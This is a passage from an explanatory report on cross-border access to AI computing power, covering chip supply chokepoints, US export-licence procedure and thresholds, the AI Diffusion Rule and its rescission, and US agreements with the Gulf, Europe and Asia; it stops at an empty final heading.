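# Access to AI computing power across borders: agreements, export licences and the supplier's control

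## What is AI compute, and who can withhold it?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic these models need. The chips run by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply electricity, cooling and fast network links. A few companies design and make nearly all AI chips, and a few governments, above all the US government, can stop the chips from crossing borders. Most other countries and companies that want advanced AI have to buy chips from abroad or rent time on them.

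Developers need so many chips because AI models require so much arithmetic. To train a model, a developer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A single H100 at full speed would need about 320 years to reach the threshold. Ten thousand would need about 12 days, and rather longer in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The leading developers go well past 10²⁵ operations, run many experiments before the final training run, and then need more chips to answer users' requests (inference).

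*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins are wide (1 to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind) because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a leading developer grows at that pace, chips that reach a buyer abroad a year late add only about a quarter as much computing power, relative to the leader's total, as they would have on time.

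Electricity is a constraint too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. A buyer usually has to commit to a building and a power supply well before the chips arrive.

### Total processing performance

US export rules need a number that separates a controlled chip from an ordinary one. They use total processing performance (TPP):

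TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on, and a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. At 16 bits, the H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, and 989 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion, which gives almost the same result, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. According to Epoch AI, the choice of format makes little difference for most AI chips, because halving the bit length usually doubles peak speed.

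The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the export controls, rewrote its main category for AI chips, 3A090, in 2023. One aim was to simplify the calculations (BIS, 2023). A chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more falls into the upper tier of that category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

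Regulators also add up TPP across a whole site. A BIS rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for data centres that serve Chinese and certain other customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which matches the formula (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758). The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but gets the same score, because TPP counts only arithmetic. Chips with equal scores can therefore perform quite differently in real use.

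### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Anyone with a copy of an algorithm or a data set can pass it on, but chips are harder to obtain. Ansari lists three properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI: large training runs use enough power for others to detect them, suppliers can exclude a buyer, and regulators can count operations. Several parties, at different steps of the supply chain, can exclude a buyer.

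Nvidia shipped 65.5% of the AI computing capacity that the five largest chip designers delivered in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google shipped about 22%, AMD and Amazon about 5% each, and Huawei of China 3%. The four American companies together account for about 97%. Google and Amazon have put most of their chips into their own data centres, so a foreign buyer who wants to own chips in quantity mostly has to go to Nvidia, AMD or Huawei. Few foreign buyers have much influence over Nvidia. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026, and Semafor's *Nvidia posts blowout quarter amid sustained chip demand* (2026) describes that spending as concentrated among a handful of buyers.

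Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design their chips but order them from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. For advanced AI chips, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The market research firm Counterpoint Research puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6% for Samsung of South Korea and 5% for SMIC of China. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% for the second quarter. Both figures cover all chips, including simple ones, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI chip production. TSMC does have some competition in the most advanced chips. Intel and Samsung both released chips of the newest generation (2 nanometres) in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026*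 (2026), though these were for laptops and phones.

A supplier can withhold chips without hostile intent if its factories are full. TrendForce reports that orders for AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines fully booked. A buyer at the back of the queue is in much the same position as one the supplier has refused.

A country that designs its own advanced chips and has them made in Taiwan may still need US approval to get them. Under the November 2026 rule, foundries and the firms that package and test chips need a US licence to hand over certain advanced chips, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that designers in Israel and some other countries cannot qualify as authorized and face immediate disruption if BIS has not already approved them.

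An AI processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Three companies supply this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung 50% and 33% of the market, and the American company Micron 18%, for the second quarter of 2026. Joining memory and processor in one package is another bottleneck, and Counterpoint Research found that demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter.

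Lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are further back in the supply chain. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines commercially. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports that Chinese chipmakers cannot get them. The Dutch government announced its first restrictions on ASML's exports in 2023 and later widened them. AP describes the measures as part of a US policy to limit China's access to such technology. Withholding these machines affects who will be able to make chips in five or ten years, not next month's chip shipments, and it helps explain why SMIC and Huawei remain small as alternative suppliers.

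Server assembly is the most open step. Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn and others mount the chips in servers, so no single assembler could cut off a determined buyer. But servers that contain controlled chips are also controlled, under their own category (4A090), so switching assemblers does not remove the need for US permission.

The last step is the cloud, where companies rent out computing power. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the most advanced developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

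### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

US law applies to an H100 shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, even if the chip never enters the United States. It applies through the foreign direct product rule, part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods with military uses.

For an AI chip to fall under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, it must belong to a listed category, such as 3A090, and have a link to American technology. The link exists if the chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where any essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a direct product. All advanced foundries use such equipment, so the rules cover practically every advanced AI chip they make, whoever designed it.

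The rule also has a geographical test. It once covered only chips bound for listed countries or for companies headquartered in certain places, but it now applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan for licensing AI chips across the world.

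Whether a chip covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the destination, the end user and the end use. Before November 2026 the United States required licences for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). It also required them for companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. A German company that buys chips for a data centre in Germany generally needs no licence. But the list can change quickly. The November rule took effect on the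 19th, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection.

The EAR apply to three kinds of movement:

- An export takes an item out of the United States.
- A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. The trip from Taiwan to Malaysia is one.
- An in-country transfer changes the item's end user or end use within a single foreign country, as when a Malaysian owner sells its chips to a neighbour.

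US control continues after delivery because the rules also cover transfers within a country. Chips already installed abroad can need a new US authorisation if the operator starts using them for restricted customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster add that this applies even if the company that now has the chips had no part in the original sale.

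### Four routes to compute

Buyers abroad rely on four kinds of arrangement, which bind different parties.

| Arrangement | Parties | What the buyer gains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between governments | Two or more states | A political commitment to allow or encourage supply | Each licence, and whether any company will sell |
| Export licence | BIS and the exporter | Permission for a stated shipment to a stated recipient, usually with conditions | Whether the exporter ships |
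| Purchase contract | A chip or server company and the buyer | Ownership of the chips | Government permission, now and after delivery |
| Rental contract | A cloud company and its customer | Use of the chips over a network | Whether the cloud company obtains its own chips and keeps the service running |

Renting computing power gives a customer what lawyers call remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as using chips in another company's data centre, without any transfer of the hardware, software or technology to the customer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that the Export Administration Regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The November 2026 rule changed that for some customers.

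A buyer can choose between owning and renting, but otherwise mostly needs these arrangements in combination. For example, a Malaysian company that wants 20,000 H200s for a data centre outside Kuala Lumpur needs a purchase contract with Nvidia or a server company. Since 19 November 2026, such a shipment has also needed a licence from BIS, because the company is not American. An agreement between Malaysia and the United States might make that licence easier to get, but could not replace it. Either BIS or Nvidia could hold up the order alone, BIS by taking a long time over the application or Nvidia by sending the chips to a larger customer. If, for illustration, government backing, the licence and the seller's delivery each had an independent 90% chance of coming through on time, the chance of all three doing so would be about 73%.

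The company could instead rent computing power from a provider. It would then have no chips of its own to license, but the provider would still need to have obtained its chips lawfully and could later restrict or end the service. If the company had a Chinese parent, the rental itself could fall under the new US rules.

The Malaysian buyer has no contract with TSMC, SK Hynix or ASML, though each could stop the delivery. It may not deal with BIS either, since the seller usually applies for the licence, and it may learn of a refusal only from the seller.

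## How does an export licence for AI chips work?

The seller applies to BIS for a licence to export the 20,000 H200s that the Malaysian company wants. The application describes the chips, their intended use and the companies involved in the sale. The buyer has little direct role after that.

### From application to decision

BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR that covers licence processing, sets the timetable. As of March 2026, it gives the government 90 calendar days from when BIS enters an application in its electronic system to decide it or refer it to the President. BIS has the first nine days to check the paperwork and the classification of the chips, and to decide the case itself or send it to other departments.

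The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. AI chips mainly concern Defense and State, because BIS controls the chips for "regional stability". Energy concentrates on goods with nuclear uses. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval (with or without conditions) or denial, and must cite a legal basis for a denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees.

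| Stage | Days allowed |
|---|---|
| Initial processing by BIS | 9 |
| Recommendations from the reviewing departments | 30 |
| Decision by the chair of the Operating Committee | 14 |
| Time for a department to object | 5 |
| Majority vote of the Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 11 |
| Time for a department to object | 5 |
| Majority vote of the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs | 11 |
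| Time for a department to appeal to the President | 5 |
| **Total** | **90** |

An application can take much longer than 90 days because several kinds of waiting do not count towards that total. The clock can stop while the seller answers questions or negotiates conditions, and while US officials check that the recipient is real and reliable. If the recipient or its government prevents this check, BIS takes that into account. The clock also stops while the United States seeks assurances from the buyer's government about how the chips will be used. BIS has five days to send the request to the Secretary of State, the Secretary has ten more to approach the foreign government, and the licence must be issued within five days of the assurances arriving. The foreign government has no deadline for its reply. If BIS itself runs late, the application is not automatically approved.

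The likely outcome depends on the review standard that the regulations set for each kind of application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Case-by-case review presumes neither outcome, and it gives applicants the least guidance because BIS has the most freedom to decide.

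BIS can change the standard it uses to review licence applications without changing who needs a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In November 2026, BIS also chose case-by-case review for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

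If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it has to notify the applicant by letter within five days of that decision. The letter gives the legal basis, the specific reasons as far as national security allows, and any changes that would let BIS reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the letter, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. A buyer abroad may have to persuade the seller to contest the refusal.

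### What a licence permits, and how it can end

A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties that the seller described in the application and its supporting letters. A false or misleading statement in those documents makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it. The seller must tell the buyer which licence conditions apply to the buyer.

Those conditions can cover more than the shipment itself. For exports to China, the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of each product at 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States. It also requires the recipient to screen its own customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

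Licences for AI chips generally last one year, and the seller has to ship everything within that time or ask for an extension. BIS introduced the one-year term in January 2025. Its November 2026 rule repealed most of the other changes made then, but does not list Part 750, which contains the term, among the parts it amends, so the term probably still applies. A seller who expects deliveries to take longer, for example to a data centre whose owner installs chips in stages over several years, can ask for more time in the application.

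Small changes to a licensed export, such as a lower price or a new address for the buyer in the same country, need no new permission. Most other changes require a replacement licence.

Under *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any export licence, in whole or in part, without notice. It can stop a shipment at any stage and order a cargo already at sea to turn back or unload at a port on the way. The buyer need not have done anything wrong. In a clarifying rule, BIS (2011) explained that this power covers licensed exports in which the United States later comes to have an interest, including a foreign policy interest. A licence is therefore poor security for a lender, because the government can withdraw its approval at any time until the chips arrive.

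### Approved data centres and letters to named firms

In October 2024 BIS extended validated end-user (VEU) status to data centres, so that a company ordering chips every few months could get approval once instead of having its suppliers apply for a licence for each sale. A company could apply to BIS if it was in a country where chip exports needed a licence, other than the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5, and it had to accept security conditions. Under Part 750, BIS is supposed to resolve these requests within 30 days.

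The company that owned the chips applied, so the buyer dealt with BIS directly. BIS later added that if another company operated the chips, both the owner and the operator needed the status. The arrangement lasted about two years. The November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

BIS can also require a licence where the published rules would not, by sending the exporter an "is informed" letter. The name comes from the regulations, under which an exporter needs a licence once BIS informs it that it does. The November rule includes a new power of this kind for data centres. WilmerHale explains that BIS may notify companies, individually or by amending the regulations, that they need a licence to send specified items to certain persons or destinations. The ground, according to National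 Law Review, is an unacceptable risk that the items will end up in a data centre that serves restricted customers above the rule's threshold.

Suppose a German data-centre company, which would normally need no licence, was about to rent a large share of its H200s to a Chinese developer. If BIS suspected this, it could write to Nvidia and require a licence for further shipments. AMD could keep selling to the same company until it received its own letter from BIS or learned of the plan.

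### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, most countries outside the arms-embargoed group could buy AI chips without a US licence. The Biden administration set out to change that in its last week in office with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement, eased by country in three tiers.

- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. Companies based there could generally buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the tier, or rent out enough of them for an outsider to train a very large model.
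- **Middle tier:** every country in neither of the other groups, including Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so Poland and Portugal, for example, were in this one.
- **Bottom tier:** Macau and the countries of group D:5, including China and Russia. The existing strict controls stayed in place.

The new limits applied to the middle tier. BIS wanted these countries to have enough computing power for ordinary uses of AI, but not enough to train the most advanced models. It stated the limits in TPP. At 15,824 TPP per H100, they convert to the following numbers of chips.

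| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved operator, per company per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
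| The same, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

An order of 20,000 H200s is about 316 million TPP, nearly 12 times the low-volume limit, so the Malaysian company would have needed a licence. Its order alone would have used 40% of Malaysia's entire allowance until the end of 2027. BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, and under a policy of denial after that. To keep count, BIS required each application to include a purchase order for the actual number of chips, and said it would publish running totals.

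A country's cap of 50,000 H100s would have equalled about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Operators with validated status could install many more chips, and these did not count against the country's cap. BIS set limits for these operators to keep them about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need.

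The rule also split validated status into two versions. Companies from the middle tier could apply for the national version, with the limits in the table. Companies from the top tier could apply for the universal version, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For many middle-tier countries, the easiest way to get a large amount of advanced computing power would have been to host an American cloud company and rent from it.

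### Eighteen months without enforcement

The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and had told enforcement staff not to apply it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports.

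BIS did not replace or formally repeal the old rule that year. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, although BIS had said it would not enforce it. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Under that act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn it.

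The GAO answered on 12 May in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), which considered BIS's two announcements separately. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so the act did not apply to it. The decision not to enforce was final and counted as a rule. The Commerce Department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. The GAO replied that an agency exercises discretion when it sets priorities or decides when to check compliance, whereas BIS had set aside the entire rule for everyone it covered. As evidence that the announcement affected people outside the agency, the GAO cited the department's own statement that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". Until BIS completed a repeal, the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

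The finding had little practical effect, because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, but it added to the confusion, according to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Pillsbury, another law firm, said companies were left to make compliance decisions based on risk. The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, for Chinese-owned companies in other countries, into a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did on 31 May 2026, more than a year after announcing that it would not enforce the rule.

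By then the administration had also tried and dropped a replacement. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters, saw a draft in between. It sorted orders by size instead of sorting countries into tiers:

- Fewer than 1,000 chips could qualify for an exemption, if the exporter monitored them and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster.
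- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the US government.
- For up to 200,000 chips, US export control officials might also visit the site.
- From 200,000 chips, officials were considering a demand for investment in American AI data centres, or for security guarantees.

The draft also covered close allies, which the Diffusion Rule had mostly exempted. The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and cited its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which had promised to invest in the United States, as the model. Licences under those agreements reportedly required buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent in their own country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* concludes that the same terms elsewhere would have doubled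 the cost of a large cluster. That is probably too strong, since the buyer would have owned the American investment, but it would still have had to raise twice the capital. BIS gave no reason for the withdrawal, and a US official told Reuters that the proposal had never got beyond an early draft.

### The formal rescission

BIS removed the Diffusion Rule from its regulations on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), noting that it had never enforced the rule. It removed the country caps, the worldwide licence requirement, the exception for allies and the low-volume exception. Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept an exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive chips to develop, produce or store them.

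A list of countries to which exports need a licence has now replaced the tiers. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to it after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. BIS warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

The rule seems to have been contentious even within the government. BIS (2026) said it was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to introduce its own regulation. WilmerHale read this wording as a sign that departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

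### Fixed limits or case-by-case decisions

Both administrations wanted to keep the best chips away from China and sell them to most other countries, but they differed over how much to decide in advance.

The Biden administration's BIS argued for published limits because they let buyers and sellers plan ahead. It set out its allocations for three years and cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the 2026 draft could help to stop smuggling to China. But he also thought its worldwide licence requirement suggested that the administration behind it wanted leverage over its allies more than security. An ally whose licence is late would struggle to tell whether US officials are worried about diversion or waiting for a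 concession on something else.

The Trump administration treats that leverage as an advantage. Its agreements in the Gulf brought promises of investment, and a government that already has a published right to buy 50,000 chips has less reason to promise anything in return. The United States still had some room to bargain under the Diffusion Rule, because a country could double its cap by giving security assurances, but promising investment did not raise the cap.

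Critics of the Diffusion Rule objected to its limits, and giving officials the discretion to refuse any order would hardly satisfy them. Nvidia and AMD argued that the rule could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not count on the United States for the AI they needed. A spokesman for the European Commission said that EU countries should be able to buy American chips without limitations.

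Discretion also lets the government restrict sales quickly when threats change. The November rule took effect within days, whereas the Diffusion Rule followed a year of study and gave exporters four months to prepare. There is much less evidence that discretion speeds up approvals, since a case-by-case application goes through the same 90-day procedure with the same pauses. The Diffusion Rule's low-volume exception would have let a buyer of 1,500 H100s skip that procedure.

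For buyers, the main weakness of the fixed limits was that they did not last. A new administration abandoned the three-year schedule by press release after four months. A Malaysian company that had planned around the schedule would have done well at first, because BIS did not apply the cap for eighteen months. In November 2026, the company would have found that it needed a licence and that Malaysia no longer had a published allowance.

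## What do agreements between governments promise?

A government can try to secure chips for its companies by negotiating with Washington. Since 2024 the United States has entered arrangements on AI chips with partners in the Gulf, Europe and Asia. Several specify how much the buyer will spend or invest, but none appears to require BIS to issue a licence.

### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

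In US law, a treaty is an agreement that the President ratifies after two-thirds of the Senate has consented. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the President concludes it without that vote, on the authority of a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers. A political commitment, which governments call a memorandum of understanding, joint statement or declaration, is not legally binding. A government that breaks one risks a diplomatic dispute but not a legal claim.

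Some memoranda are binding, so the wording of an agreement is a better guide than its title to whether it is binding. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) distinguishes binding agreements, which "enter into force", from non-binding ones, which "become operative". Non-binding texts also tend to use "participants" instead of "parties", and "intend to" instead of "shall".

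Political commitments can deal with serious matters. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum that the United States signed with Iran in June 2026 was a political commitment. Under a 2022 law, the State Department must send Congress any non-binding texts likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and publish most of them. The law exempts texts that rest on the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. A buyer can therefore read much of what the United States has agreed with other countries, but not necessarily all of it.

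### The main arrangements

| Arrangement | Legal form | What the recipient must do | What the supplier must do | Quantities or dates | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (UAE), April 2024 | Contract between companies, with assurances to both governments | Follow US trade and security rules; remove Chinese equipment | Microsoft invests and provides cloud services; no announced US duty to license chips | $1.5 billion investment; no announced number of chips | Terms not public |
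| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | US executive order | Nothing, unless it signs a contract | Commerce Department selects export packages for government support | None for chips | Order creates no enforceable rights |
| EU and US, August 2025 | Political commitment (joint statement) | Intends to buy chips and align its security rules with US ones | US tries to ease exports once those rules are in place | At least $40 billion of chips, no deadline | No procedure |
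| UK and US, September 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | Intends to cooperate on research, standards and exports | The same | None for chips | No procedure; 180 days' notice to leave |
| Japan and US, October 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | The same, plus strict enforcement of technology controls | The same | None for chips | No procedure; 180 days' notice to leave |
| South Korea and US, October 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | Similar to Japan | Similar to Japan | None announced for chips | None announced |
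| Saudi Arabia and US, November 2025 | Partnership announced in a joint statement | Government assurances; separate investment pledge | Partnership "encompasses" chip supply | None announced; separate approval for up to 35,000 chips | None announced |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | Political declaration | Cooperate on supply chains | The same | None announced for chips | None announced |

### Assurances from the Gulf

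The United States has asked for the most detailed promises where it worries that chips or know-how could reach China. G42, an Emirati AI company with links to the state, had worked with Chinese suppliers. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement was between the companies, which drew it up in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. G42 agreed to follow US rules on trade and security and to remove Chinese equipment from its operations.

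Microsoft described the agreement as binding, which makes it unusual among these arrangements. But the duties Microsoft announced fell on the companies. Microsoft still needed US licences to ship advanced chips to the UAE, and it did not announce any US promise to grant them. The US government negotiated a separate framework with the UAE in 2025.

Saudi Arabia gave its assurances government to government, as a condition of buying advanced chips, according to a US document that Alper and Nellis saw. On 18 November 2025 the Saudi foreign minister and the US Secretary of State signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US say Strategic AI Partnership includes advanced semiconductor supply* (2025). The two governments' joint statement describes a partnership that "encompasses the supply of advanced semiconductors", but that wording does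 not commit anyone to a number of chips or a delivery date.

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Saudi Arabia has committed to invest nearly $1 trillion in the United States, up from $600 billion in May.

In a separate announcement, the *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorised Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was still discussing with them at the time of the announcement. Earlier that day, according to the newspaper Business Recorder, Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered less than 6% of its planned purchase.

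AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, acknowledged that some observers might see the Saudi visit as producing mostly "agreements to make agreements", though it counted the chip approvals among the concrete results. The approvals were more useful to Humain than the partnership because they allowed a seller to ship chips. But "up to 35,000" is a maximum, and the department's statement does not require Nvidia to fill the order or BIS to approve the next one.

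### Technology deals with allies

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which the United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2025, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The two governments intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models". They also plan joint research programmes that would let British and American scientists share some public computing power. The memorandum sets no amounts and commits neither government to spend money.

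Companies promised more than the governments did. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the memorandum, mostly in AI infrastructure. By October 2026 the companies had abandoned some of these pledges, and the memorandum gave Britain no means of enforcing them.

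The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) is similar. The two governments intend to promote exports of both countries' AI hardware and software, and to enforce existing technology protections rigorously and strengthen them. The memorandum states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations under domestic or international law.

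South Korea's memorandum is also non-binding and has the same two aims, exports and the protection of computing technology, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. Both countries already had formal science agreements with the United States. A former US official told the American Institute of Physics that the drafters had explicitly designed the new deals not to conflict with those agreements.

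In a joint trade statement with the United States in August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. That would buy about 1.4 million chips at the price Business Recorder estimated for the Gulf export approvals, about $1 billion for 35,000. The EU also said it intended to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones. The United States said it would try to facilitate the exports once those requirements were in place.

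The statement does not specify who would pay for the chips. Companies and national governments would have to place most of the orders, and the European Commission cannot make them do so. The American side of the bargain is also hard to measure, because European buyers generally need no US licence, even after the November 2026 rule. The US government therefore has little to ease unless it first introduces a restriction.

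### Pax Silica and the export programme

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Thirty-five countries, perhaps including some of the same ones, had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement on expanding access to AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, so countries that sign it are also taking a position on their own AI laws.

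The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the State Department had always presented the initiative as more about AI than about semiconductors. Some Indian commentators had nevertheless expected a club whose members would control the chokepoints in chip production. Membership might help a country attract investment or get a hearing in Washington, but it has not guaranteed easier access to chips, even for the founders. BIS's November 2026 rule, for example, tightened licensing for buyers in Singapore and chip designers in Israel.

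The American AI Exports Program is a US policy that other countries can use, although they are not parties to it. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set it up. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for export, and the department selects some for government support, which can include loans and guarantees. This support could make a project in a poorer country much easier to finance. The selected companies must still comply with export controls and obtain any licences they need.

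The programme's aims are also hard to reconcile with a threat Trump made on 20 November 2026. AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* reports that he told reporters American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. If he carries out the threat, American cloud companies could be reluctant to build in a country even if it has a political commitment from Washington to promote AI exports.

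### Is there a duty to issue licences?

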